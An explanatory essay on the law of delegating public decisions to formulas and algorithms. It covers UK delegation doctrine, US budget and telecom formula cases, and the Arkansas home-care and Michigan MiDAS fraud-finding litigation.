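# Handing government decisions to algorithms: precedents from public administration and their lessons for AI policy advice

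## Who may take a public decision, and what it means to hand one over

Algorithmic decision-making in government means using a formula or a computer program to make an official decision, or to inform the person who makes it. The formula can be as simple as one that raises a pension each year in line with prices. Governments have also recently started using language models, which are AI systems trained on text to write, classify and answer questions. By 2023 the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, had listed 55 algorithmic tools in UK public authorities, according to the legal scholar Oliver Butler's *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* (2025). *AI and Public Law* (2025), by the UK Supreme Court justice Philip Sales, cites a 2024 National Audit Office survey in which 70% of government bodies were piloting AI or planning to use it.

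Judges worked out most of the relevant law in older cases, where a minister or board had too much to do and a subordinate, colleague or outside expert could do it for them. The first question in that law is who holds the power to decide.

### From the constitution to the official's desk

In most democracies, a written constitution gives a legislature the power to make law. Britain has no single written constitution, but its Parliament holds the same power. No legislature can rule on every visa or benefit claim, so it passes statutes that empower ministers and agencies, who rely on their staff. Delegation means giving one's power to decide to another person, body or system. Subdelegation means passing on a power that was itself delegated. An act done without legal power is ultra vires, and a court can set it aside.

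*British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), a House of Lords case about gas cylinders, illustrates the chain. In 1966 Parliament empowered the Board of Trade to make grants to firms that bought new machinery. Parliament fixed the standard rate at 20% of the cost and defined the plant that qualified, but it said only that the Board "may" pay. This gave the Board discretion, the freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes. The Board then made its own rule that it would pay nothing on any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen, which had spent over £4 million on cylinders at about £20 each, sued.

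The £25 floor was a general rule, while the refusal to pay British Oxygen was a decision in a single case. Lawyers attach different safeguards to the two, most visibly in the United States. A US agency making a general rule must usually publish a proposal, take public comments and answer the significant ones when it issues the final version, a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking. In single cases, people have a constitutional right to due process, which means notice, reasons and a hearing before the state takes away their liberty or property, which can include a welfare benefit. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng, who says American due process has forced more disclosure about automated systems than any other country's law, because officials who must justify an output have to reveal the inputs.

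English judges impose a similar duty, which they call procedural fairness. Maxwell and Tomlinson point out that it may require telling a person how the technology behind a technology-assisted decision works, because without knowing this the person cannot say much in reply.

Someone who thinks a public decision is unlawful can ask for judicial review, in which a court checks whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. Judges in England ask whether the procedure was fair, whether the decision-maker stayed within their legal powers, and whether the result was within the range of reasonable responses. They normally work from written evidence, without cross-examination, and expect a claim within three months. Sales doubts that these practices suit challenges to software, because a claimant may need more than three months just to find out how a system works.

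### Whoever receives a discretion must use it

The common law, the law that judges build up case by case, has long held that a person entrusted with a discretion must exercise it personally unless the law allows otherwise. That person may still adopt a policy. In *British Oxygen* Lord Reid accepted that a ministry facing many similar applications will end up with a policy precise enough to call a rule. He saw no harm in that as long as the ministry was willing to hear anyone with something new to say, though not necessarily in person. An authority must not "refuse to listen at all". The company lost on this point because the Board's officials had considered its arguments.

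This standard is easy to meet, and courts have varied in how strictly they apply it. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* describes some cases in which judges demanded more flexibility than Lord Reid did, and others in which they let human officials apply a policy almost automatically. Maxwell and Tomlinson think the rule against applying a policy blindly covers policies written in code as much as those written in documents. If so, a program that can't handle an unexpected application is open to legal challenge unless a person can step in.

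An official may also take advice on a decision, but may not let the adviser dictate it. In the leading case, *Lavender*, which Butler recounts, a housing minister refused to release land for mineral working unless the Minister of Agriculture had no objection. The court struck down the policy because it excluded every consideration except the other minister's objection. The UK Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *New College London*, a case about student visas. Colleges issued a confirmation that an applicant had a place, and the immigration service gave it great weight. The judges held that the service still made the final decision, partly because it refused a significant number of applicants who held a confirmation. They thus treated how often officials departed from the advice as evidence of whether those officials were making the decision themselves.

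A public body can sometimes delegate part of a power. The Conservators of the River Cam, who manage the river at Cambridge, wanted their river manager to prosecute unlawful punt operators. In *Noon v Matthews* (2014) the High Court held that the Conservators had to set the prosecution policy themselves, but could then let the manager decide on individual prosecutions.

### The Carltona principle

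Ministers have far more freedom to let others decide for them. In 1943 the owners of a factory, Carltona Ltd, challenged a wartime requisition order because a civil servant had made it rather than the office-holder named in the regulations. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge. Lord Greene said that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", a passage the UK Supreme Court quoted in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). Officials normally act under the minister's authority, and the minister answers to Parliament for what they do.

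The barristers' seminar notes in FTB's *Government Powers* (2020) explain that the official is the minister's *alter ego*, or other self. The official's decision is in law the minister's own, so lawyers do not, strictly, call this delegation. Courts have since extended the principle to staff of executive agencies such as the Highways Agency, but have refused to extend it to office-holders with duties of their own. For example, a prison governor could not authorise a prisoner's segregation beyond 72 hours on the Secretary of State's behalf, because Parliament had meant the Secretary of State's decision to be a safeguard against the governor's.

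In *Adams*, the UK Supreme Court held that a minister must sometimes decide in person. A junior minister had signed the 1973 order that detained Gerry Adams without trial, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered the case. The judges gave weight to the seriousness of detention, but more to the wording of the legislation, which distinguished between making an order, a power given to the Secretary of State, and signing one, which other ministers could also do. In 2023 Parliament enacted provisions designed to reverse the ruling retrospectively, as Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams* recounts.

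An older case, *Skinner* (1968), is closer to computers because it concerned a measuring device. A motorist argued that the minister should have personally approved the device police used for breath tests. An inaccurate device would lead to the arrest of innocent drivers if it read too high and leave dangerous drivers on the road if it read too low. The Court of Appeal acknowledged that the matter was important but held that an official could approve the device.

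### Three kinds of program

A rule-based system follows steps that people wrote in advance. Sales (2025), in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, gives the example of a grant towards pensioners' electricity bills, where the program checks eligibility using the logic "if A, then B". Anyone who can read the rule can see what the program will do, so when something goes wrong, the fault is usually in the rule itself. Universal Credit, the British benefit for people on low incomes, counted wages in the monthly period in which they arrived. When a payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid early, two months' wages could be counted in one period, and the benefit dropped sharply. The government defended the rule as a simple basis for automated calculation for millions of claimants, but the Court of Appeal held it irrational in *Johnson* (2020).

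A statistical model predicts or scores a case from patterns in past data. In 2014 the Home Office told the testing company ETS to find people who had sat an English test on behalf of visa applicants. ETS's voice-recognition software flagged 97% of 58,000 results. Butler calls the rate implausibly high, yet the Home Office relied on the results to withdraw thousands of student visas. Although nobody writes the rule inside such a model, people choose the technique, the training data, and how many innocent people it may flag for each cheat it catches, and these are policy choices even when an engineer makes them.

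Language models can do work that once required an official who could read and write. The British government says a typical housing development application runs to 4,000 pages. A planning officer could ask a language model to read those pages, summarise the objections and draft a decision letter with reasons. The reasons may read well even if no official has thought about them. AUSPUBLAW discusses how a duty to give reasons achieves less once software can produce them on request.

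### What the machine does: a five-step scale

The same program can carry very different authority in two offices, so it helps to describe separately what officials let it do.

1. The machine calculates. It works out a figure from inputs and a formula, such as the size of a grant.
2. The machine classifies. It puts a case in a category or gives it a score. The Home Office has used a "visa streaming" tool that gave each application a risk rating.
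3. The machine recommends. It proposes an outcome, which has no legal effect until a person or body adopts it.
4. The machine drafts. It writes the text of a decision, a rule or a policy for someone to amend and approve.
5. The machine decides. Its output takes legal effect without a person considering the individual case. This is an automated decision.

A machine belongs on the highest step it reaches. If a benefit payment goes out on a calculated figure that no one looks at, the machine has made the decision. Human sign-off, an official's formal approval of an output, keeps the machine on a lower step, at least on paper. Under default approval, a recommendation takes effect unless someone objects, so the machine is on the fifth step for every case that nobody opens. Sign-off can also fail as a check because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence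 shows it is wrong.

### Butler's argument: a rule against delegation that permits most of it

Butler argues that the rule against delegation mostly does not keep officials in charge of all this, because judges in the 1940s shaped it around the needs of a large civil service.

He first complains that courts focus on who takes the final decision. In *Oladehinde*, a deportation case, Lord Griffiths conceded that an official's initial decision to deport starts a process that may be hard to reverse. He still allowed officials to take it, partly because the case would be reviewed again before the Secretary of State was asked to sign the deportation order. By that reasoning, a machine may recommend or draft almost anything as long as an official signs the final decision.

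Courts also tend to treat a power as either wholly delegable or not delegable at all. Since no minister could handle every case, judges infer that Parliament meant the entire power to be delegable, including the few decisions a minister could easily have made personally. Once a power may pass to civil servants, judges will question the choice of civil servant only if it was irrational. Private contractors mostly fall outside the *Carltona* principle, but an official can get round this limit by signing the contractor's output.

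The rule against delegation therefore has an odd result. It hardly applies when a software company picks the training data and the acceptable error rate and a junior official approves each result in seconds. There is more legal doubt when a minister settles every important feature of a system and then lets it issue decisions, even though the minister has decided far more.

Butler would rather build on *Noon v Matthews*. A minister cannot review thousands of cases but can make a few design choices, and the law could require ministers to make those choices themselves while letting them delegate the rest, perhaps even final decisions. He is not hopeful that judges will adopt this approach. In *Adams*, the court treated the seriousness of a decision as secondary to the statutory text, and statutes rarely mention design choices. *Skinner* is a greater obstacle, because the minister in that case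 did not have to consider the machine's accuracy.

Butler's argument concerns one doctrine, and other rules of judicial review address some of the same issues. Sales suggests that relying on a system could be lawful if the official exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data. He also points to the *Tameside* duty, which requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to gather the relevant information, and would extend it to the risk of bias in the system itself. Sales is a judge, but he made these proposals in a lecture, so they do not bind any court.

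Parliament has adopted a distinction similar to the one Butler criticises. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's data protection regulation has given people the right to receive information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome when a significant decision about them is based solely on automated processing. Huq explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) that these safeguards do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the result.

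### Can a program be an "official"?

Sales warns public bodies not to assume that *Carltona* covers a program as it covers a civil servant. If it did, the program's decisions would be the minister's, and the fifth step would need no new law. He also thinks that a statutory power to delegate to a human being does not necessarily cover an automated system.

Lord Greene gave two grounds for the principle, and only the first clearly extends to a program. The first was necessity, since public business would stop if ministers had to do everything. That applies to a program at least as well as to a clerk. The second was responsibility, since the official is someone of suitable rank who works under the minister and can explain what happened. A program does not meet any of these conditions. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, relies on this second ground, arguing that public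 law by default attributes the use of statutory powers to a human being with political and social responsibility, so lawyers should be sceptical that such powers can be automated.

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2017) takes the opposite view, arguing that machine learning is a machine like any other and that governments have always relied on instruments such as scales. *Skinner* fits this view well, because the breath-test device was never anyone's *alter ego*. An official approved it and the police used it. But a breath test measures a fact, so its result can be correct or incorrect. The comparison works for machines that calculate and for some that classify. It is much weaker where the law leaves a choice between several lawful outcomes, because the official who buys the instrument has not yet made that choice.

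Even sorting requests can amount to exercising the power to decide them. The High Court of Australia considered a power that a minister held personally, where civil servants used guidelines to decide which requests the minister would see. According to Administrative Law Matters, a legal blog, the judges agreed that some sorting was lawful. The majority objected because the staff were applying the same criteria as the minister, and so were exercising the minister's power. A program that screened requests on those criteria would presumably meet the same objection.

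Courts and legislatures in Italy, France and Germany have dealt more directly with whether a machine may exercise discretion. In England and Wales the question is still open. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on automated decisions in the public sector. According to SCL's summary, *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*, one of the unanswered questions is whether a public body may lawfully use such a system to carry out a particular statutory function at all.

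## US statutes that let a formula or an outside adviser set the figure

Legislatures delegated decisions to formulas long before anyone proposed delegating them to AI. A formula in a statute can raise or cut spending every year without another vote, and the US Congress has used formulas for some of its most contentious choices, including how deeply to cut the federal budget. Someone still has to supply the numbers for the formula, and in the leading case a court struck down the mechanism because Congress had given that job to the wrong official.

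### The automatic budget cuts of 1985

The federal deficit reached $212 billion in fiscal year 1985, about 5% of the economy, and Congress and President Reagan could not agree on how to reduce it. That December they enacted the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its three Senate sponsors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), the Act set a maximum deficit for each year, falling from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991, and left Congress and the President to find the savings. If they missed a target, automatic cuts called sequestration would make up the difference. One of the Act's authors later said the aim was to force a compromise by threatening the cuts, never to trigger them.

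Congress made the main political choices in advance. Half of any cut would come from defence and half from everything else, and within each half most programmes would lose the same percentage. Social Security pensions, food stamps and several other programmes were exempt. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, could lose no more than 1% in 1986 and 2% in later years.

Each August the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the President, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress, would separately estimate the coming year's deficit. If the deficit was too far over the limit, they would calculate the cuts to each programme, average their figures where they differed and send a joint report to the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office. The Comptroller General could change their figures before reporting to the President,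 who then had to order exactly those cuts. The order took effect in October unless Congress passed savings of its own first.

GAO's *Budget Reductions for FY 1986* (1986) shows the calculations for the first round, which followed a faster timetable. The Comptroller General, Charles Bowsher, put revenue at $776.0 billion and spending at $996.5 billion. The deficit of $220.5 billion was $48.6 billion over the limit, but the Act capped the first year's cut at $11.7 billion. Defence had to bear half, about $5.9 billion. Cancelling automatic increases in certain payments covered $0.5 billion of that half, leaving $5.4 billion. The President had used a power in the Act to exempt about $61.3 billion of military personnel costs, so the rest of the defence budget had to be cut by 4.9%. A similar calculation for other programmes gave a cut of 4.3%.

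Bowsher still had choices to make. OMB and CBO had left out $6.3 billion of uncommitted defence money that the Pentagon was allowed to move between accounts. He found no legal basis for leaving it out, and including it added $309 million to the defence cuts. The two offices disagreed about whether a subsidy to Washington's transit authority was exempt, and he decided it was. For certain defence accounts, he saw no reason to prefer either office's method, so he averaged their results.

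None of these choices changed the two percentages. Bowsher did not make his own economic forecast, because any forecast he might have adopted would have produced a deficit large enough to require the maximum cut. In a year with no maximum, the forecast could have determined how much money programmes lost.

### The courts accept the formula and reject the official

Congressman Mike Synar, who had voted against the Act, sued within hours of its signing. A union of Treasury employees also sued, because its retired members were losing a cost-of-living increase. They objected both to the delegation itself and to the Comptroller General's part in it.

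The first objection relied on the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving away the federal legislative power that the US Constitution assigns entirely to it. Congress may still leave discretion to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it, a phrase from a 1928 case about tariffs. Judges look for a clear general policy, clear limits on the agency's power, and standards definite enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed. They expect more guidance when the power is greater. In practice the test is easy to pass. *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a 2025 case comment in the Harvard Law Review, notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

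In *Synar v. United States* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the plaintiffs' objection that Congress had avoided the hard political choices. The judges thought Congress had made those choices by fixing the targets and specifying in detail which programmes would lose money. That left officials with "the ascertainment of facts and the prediction of facts". The judges accepted that officials could disagree in good faith about a forecast, but said the same was true of the consumer price index. They even accepted a clause that barred courts from reviewing the economic data, assumptions and methods behind the estimates.

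One weakness in this reasoning is that, outside the first year, a gloomier forecast could mean deeper cuts, and nobody could have challenged the forecast in court. The ruling on delegation was also not binding, because the judges decided the case on the other objection. The Supreme Court later left the delegation question open.

The other objection succeeded in both courts. The President appoints the Comptroller General, but only Congress can remove one, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for causes such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that Congress may not give executive power to an officer it can dismiss, because that would let it control how its own laws are carried out. The Act's defenders argued that the work was essentially mechanical. The majority disagreed because the Comptroller General had to make judgements about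 facts and interpret the Act to know which calculations it required. The President also could not "modify or recalculate" any of the results. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the outcome for different reasons, went further and described the job as making policy for the nation.

Congress had written a fallback into the Act, under which the cuts needed a vote in both houses and the President's signature. In 1987 it responded to *Bowsher* by restoring the automatic version and giving the final calculation to the director of OMB, whom the President can dismiss. The President still had to sign the result and gained no say over the figures. When a spending law passed during the year breaks the limits, the amended Act, reproduced in Budget Counsel's *BBEDCA*, requires the President to carry out OMB's calculations "without change" on the day OMB reports. The timetable in the U.S. Code's *Reports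 and orders* also puts OMB's final report and the President's order on the same day.

### A private company and the phone bill

The Universal Service Fund raises a harder question, because a private company prepares its figures. The fund subsidises phone and internet service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress created the current scheme in 1996 and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates telecommunications, to collect "sufficient" contributions from phone companies. It set no rate and no cap. The FCC calculates the rate, called the contribution factor, every three months:

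contribution factor = the fund's projected expenses for the quarter ÷ the contributing companies' projected revenue for the quarter

For the first quarter of 2022 the factor was 25.2%. The fund's expected needs equaled about a quarter of the revenue subject to the charge, from interstate and international calls and similar services. A company expecting $100 million of such revenue owed $25.2 million and could pass the cost on to its customers.

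Both projections come from the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), a non-profit corporation owned by an association of phone companies. It projects revenue by adding up the companies' own forecasts. Projecting expenses takes considerably more work, because USAC must estimate what the subsidy programmes will cost under the FCC's rules. It must send the FCC its expense projections at least 60 days before the quarter begins and its revenue figures at least 30 days before. The FCC reviews them, calculates the factor and publishes it. If the FCC takes no action in the next 14 days, the factor is "deemed approved" under the FCC's own regulations.

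During the 14 days, Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, asked the FCC to set the factor at 0%, arguing that the whole scheme was unconstitutional. The FCC did not respond, so the 25.2% rate was approved by default and took effect.

A federal appeals court sided with Consumers' Research. It held that Congress's grant of power to the FCC and the FCC's grant of power to the company were unlawful in combination, partly because the public could not tell which of the three was responsible for the charge. It did not decide whether either grant was unlawful on its own. The US Supreme Court reversed the ruling by six votes to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

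Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, found an intelligible principle in the word "sufficient", which she read as barring the FCC from raising less or more than the programmes need. The majority also read the statute as allowing subsidies only for services that are essential, affordable and already used by a substantial majority of households. She reasoned that the two delegations raised different constitutional concerns, so combining them could not make them unlawful if each was lawful separately.

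### Why the majority said the company only advises

The company's role raised a question under the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far the government can hand its power to private parties. Kagan compared two coal cases. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them. An agency may therefore take recommendations from private parties as long as it keeps the power to decide.

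The majority put the company in the second group. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget. The company may not make policy and must ask the FCC whenever a rule is unclear. Anyone who objects to the company's actions can have the FCC review them from scratch.

Consumers' Research argued that default approval let the company's projections become law without a decision by the FCC. Kagan answered that the FCC had already decided before the 14 days began, since it had reviewed the projections, calculated the factor and published it. In her view, the 14-day period only gave the FCC an extra chance to change its mind. Her answer would not apply to an agency that published whatever figure it received and then let the period run out, because nobody would have made a decision before the period began.

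The challengers also said the FCC's review was a rubber stamp because it so rarely changed the figures. Kagan replied that the projections could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given", and that this was what mattered in law. She added that a low rate of changes is hard to interpret. Former FCC commissioners had told the Court that the company shares its projections informally with the agency before publishing them, so the two may settle disagreements in private. The company's task may also be so narrow that there is little to dispute.

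The UK Supreme Court, by contrast, considered how often officials departed from the advice in *New London College*, the student visa case. Under the American majority's test, an agency could accept every recommendation and still be the legal decision-maker. That makes the test easy to apply, but it gives a court little reason to ask whether anyone at the agency looked at the figures.

Lower courts will have to work out how far the ruling reaches. Justice Jackson joined the majority but doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine should exist. Notice & Comment's *What FCC v. Consumers' Research Means for the Future of the Nondelegation Doctrine* described this as a poor case for testing the doctrine, because the FCC controlled the company so extensively. It suggested that a better test would be the disputes over a private horseracing authority that Congress had written into statute. Three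 days after the ruling, the Supreme Court sent those disputes back to the lower courts to reconsider.

### What the dissent attacked

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would have decided the case on Congress's delegation of power to the agency, so he did not answer the majority's argument about the company. He considered the contributions a tax and could find no case in which the Court had let an agency tax people within the United States unless Congress had set the rate. Congress had sometimes capped the total instead, but here it had set neither a rate nor a cap.

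He supported this with the fund's history. The contribution factor rose from below 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% by March 2025, although Congress had not changed the statute. He conceded that part of the rise came from falling revenue from traditional phone services, which shrank the base. But the fund's annual spending had also grown from $2.29 billion to $8.59 billion, nearly doubling after inflation.

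The majority replied that requiring a numerical limit could be meaningless, since Congress could satisfy the requirement with a cap of $5 trillion. Gorsuch thought even an absurd cap would be useful, because every member of Congress would have to defend it to voters.

He also mentioned, without deciding the point, that most of the company's directors represent either the phone industry or groups that benefit from the subsidies. Some outside groups had argued that this conflict of interest violated due process, but the parties had not made that argument. The majority found that the company only advises, which does not settle whether its advice is impartial.

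### When Congress rejects the formula's answer

Legislators can change a statutory formula when they no longer accept its results. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings targets proved harder to meet than Congress had expected, so in 1987 it raised the deficit limit for 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. In 1990 it replaced the targets with limits on annual spending and a rule that new tax and benefit laws must not increase the deficit. The Congressional Research Service also describes how officials could meet a target without improving the budget. The calculation relied on a forecast made in August, so they could delay payments until after the period it covered, or sell assets for a one-time gain.

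Congress struggled for longer with the formula for Medicare's payments to doctors. The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 created a target, called the sustainable growth rate, for total spending on doctors' services. The target grew with doctors' costs, the number of patients, economic growth per person and changes in the law. When spending exceeded the target, the formula reduced the fee for every service in a later year.

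The formula cut doctors' pay based on national spending, which none of them could control. A doctor who ordered fewer tests had almost no effect on that total and took the same cut as everyone else. Sequestration had a similar flaw. A programme that Congress had already trimmed could lose money again because other programmes had grown.

In 2002 the formula cut doctors' fees by about 5%. Doctors warned that they would stop seeing Medicare patients. Congress blocked the cut due in 2003 and blocked or reversed every later one, passing 17 such laws by 2014. Many of these laws gave only temporary relief and required the next calculation to be made as if the relief had never happened. The postponed cuts therefore accumulated, and by early 2015 doctors faced a cut of about 21%.

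This too was a form of default approval, but objecting was much harder than it was for the FCC. The FCC can revise its published rate on its own, whereas stopping a Medicare cut took a new law each time. The formula therefore still affected policy, even though Congress never let its result stand after 2002. It determined when Congress had to act, and it made repeal look expensive because official budget projections assumed that the cuts would happen. Congress abolished the formula in April 2015 and wrote the next few years' fee increases into the statute, starting at 0.5% a year.

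## Arkansas care hours and Michigan fraud findings

Congress wrote its budget and Medicare formulas into statutes, where anyone could read them. In 2016 Arkansas began using a formula to ration home care for disabled people, but its public notice of the change did not mention the formula.

The programme, ARChoices, pays aides to wash, dress and feed people who might otherwise have to live in a nursing home. Medicaid, the federal and state health insurance for people on low incomes, funds it. According to *ARChoices*, a guide by Legal Aid of Arkansas, the non-profit law firm that fought the formula, the state put the average cost of a participant at about $18,000 a year, compared with $50,000 for someone in an institution.

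Nurses from the state's Department of Human Services used to visit each applicant, ask about 30 questions and decide how many hours of help the person needed. In 2013 the department gave them a questionnaire of more than 280 questions, but they still chose the hours. In January 2016 it had a computer set the hours instead. Officials said this would save money and prevent favouritism. The federal Medicaid agency also wanted the change. According to the department's own chronology, *Court Ordered Information*, the agency approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an "objective tool".

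### From a nurse's questions to a number of hours

Under the new system, a nurse still visited and asked the questions. For everyday activities such as eating or using the toilet, the nurse generally gave a score from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). The nurse also recorded diagnoses, such as cerebral palsy, and treatments, such as dialysis. A private company's software then ran the answers through an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, which placed the person in one of 23 groups. Each group had a fixed number of weekly hours of care that the nurse could not change.

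Brant Fries, a University of Michigan researcher, developed the groups with a statistical program that searched thousands of possible ways to explain why some patients cost more to care for than others. The result was about 16 pages of fixed steps, so RUGs ran as a rule-based system derived from statistics. Arkansas officials set the hours for each group themselves. Legal Aid says the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those hours.

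Under RUGs, the state was in effect issuing automated decisions, even with a nurse present. RUGs only classified people, which might seem to place it on the second step of the five-step scale, but the group fixed each person's hours, and nobody considered whether those hours suited the person.

A departmental review in May 2016 found that 47% of participants, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. That figure does not prove that the algorithm was wrong, because some nurses may have been generous with hours, and the department released no data on the size of the cuts or increases. The individual errors that lawyers uncovered are stronger evidence that the algorithm was wrong.

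### The errors that lawyers found

Ethel Jacobs was 90 and bedridden, with advanced dementia and a feeding tube. The new system cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. At a federal trial in October 2016, her lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid, asked Fries to work through her case by hand. Fries found that the state's software had put Jacobs in a less severe group than his algorithm required (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts*, 2016). He also conceded that the software probably contained other mistakes.

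The company that wrote Arkansas's software failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, and this error lowered the care hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020).

Other problems came from the design. *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), by the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, draws on a memo in which De Liban listed the oddest results. The system recorded that a man with an amputated foot had no foot problems. It gave a person with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same hours as someone with quadriplegia alone. The second result would have occurred even if the code had no errors, because any system that sorts people into 23 groups must treat many different people alike.

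Senior staff and the director of the division that ran ARChoices testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. Calo and Citron add that its designers and the software vendors were unable or unwilling to explain it. That slightly overstates the problem, since Fries worked out Jacobs's correct group under questioning. De Liban also reconstructed much of the logic by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had asked for help. So an explanation was possible, but someone losing 11 hours of care a week could not get one from the department.

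### What each court ordered

The court's documents show a much narrower order than the one Calo and Citron describe. They write that a federal judge permanently barred the department from automating home care decisions until it could explain the reasons for them.

Legal Aid had sued on behalf of Jacobs and another client, Bradley Ledgerwood. In a July 2016 order in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, Judge D. P. Marshall told the department not to reduce Jacobs's benefits before the trial, but declined to stop it from using the assessment questionnaire or running the programme. He dismissed Ledgerwood's claim for lack of standing, the personal stake required to sue.

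After the trial, in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on notice, because the department had not adequately told her why her hours were falling. The court rejected her argument on "ascertainable standards", which was that the state must allocate care by criteria that people can discover. In a 2017 order on legal fees, Marshall called that lost argument "the core of the case". His injunction protected only Jacobs. The department promised in court to improve its notices for everyone, and it kept using the algorithm.

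In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which Calo and Citron describe, a federal court in Idaho went further the same year and held that the state's tool for setting disabled people's care budgets was so unreliable that it violated due process. More than 18% of the records behind the tool contained incomplete or unbelievable information, and officials had known that up to 15% of recipients would get too little money.

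A state court imposed the statewide ban in Arkansas under a different law, the Arkansas Administrative Procedure Act, which requires an agency to give public notice before it adopts a rule. Ledgerwood and six other participants sued in January 2017, saying their hours had fallen by 43% on average. Judge Wendell Griffen first issued a temporary order that protected only these seven people. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld it that November, finding that they were likely to win, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. On 14 May 2018 Griffen ruled in their favour and barred the department from using RUGs to allocate anyone's hours until it had properly adopted a rule.

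The department responded within days with an emergency rule that let it keep using the algorithm. Griffen blocked the rule and held the department in contempt. In April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding 5–2, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The majority reasoned that Griffen had demanded a properly adopted rule and that state law allowed emergency rules. The dissenters thought the department had gone around the judge and had produced no evidence of an emergency.

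De Liban argued that the state could have let nurses decide care hours again. But a federal Medicaid official wrote in an email that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", as quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Arkansas therefore needed federal consent to return to the nurses' judgement, even after a state court had banned the algorithm that replaced it.

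### An algorithm can be a rule

The department had published a notice in 2015, when it merged two older programmes into ARChoices. It argued that this was enough, but Griffen found that the notice did not describe the nature and significance of the change in how the state would assess people.

His ruling treats the choice of an algorithm as a matter for public rulemaking. An official who assigns 46 hours to everyone in a group has made a general rule, much as the Board of Trade did with its £25 floor in *British Oxygen*, whereas a nurse who gives one patient 46 hours has decided a single case.

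The ruling has limited weight as a precedent. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court considered only whether the plaintiffs were likely to succeed. The state later appealed the permanent ban, but the justices dismissed that appeal as moot in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) because by then the department had adopted a new rule and Griffen had lifted the ban.

For the new rulemaking, the department took written comments from the public and held five hearings around the state. When the rule came before legislators, one whose own care hours had fallen under RUGs told colleagues that he did not want others assessed that way "because it sucks", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. But a duty to consult does not oblige an agency to change its decision, and in October 2018 the department went back to using the same algorithm. By then it had a backlog of almost 2,400 applications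 and more than 2,800 overdue reassessments.

### Michigan: silence as proof of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency automated a more serious judgement, whether a person had lied to get benefits. Between 2013 and 2015, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) issued fraud findings without human review.

Workers described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal suit against companies that helped build the system. MiDAS compared claimants' statements to the agency with employers' reports. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the software could spread a quarter's pay evenly across its weeks. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could then appear to have hidden March wages, an error later repeated in Australia's Robodebt scheme. The system sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the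 person no longer checked. MiDAS recorded fraud if no answer arrived within ten days.

Fraud requires intent, and a missed message is very weak evidence of it. Yet the agency could demand the benefits back plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it took money from wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone and concluded 93% were wrong. As many as 40,000 people may have been affected, according to Michigan Public's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek damages* (2022).

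Three of them sued the agency in 2015 for taking their property without the due process guaranteed by the Michigan constitution. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they could seek damages. People can now seek damages for violations of the state constitution unless it makes another branch of government responsible for enforcing the right, or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* notes that the state cannot use governmental immunity as a defense against such claims.

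Weeks earlier, the US Supreme Court had moved federal law in the opposite direction by all but ending the practice of inferring a right to damages from the US Constitution, as the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) explains. Michigan settled the case against it later that year for $20 million.

### Citron's "technological due process"

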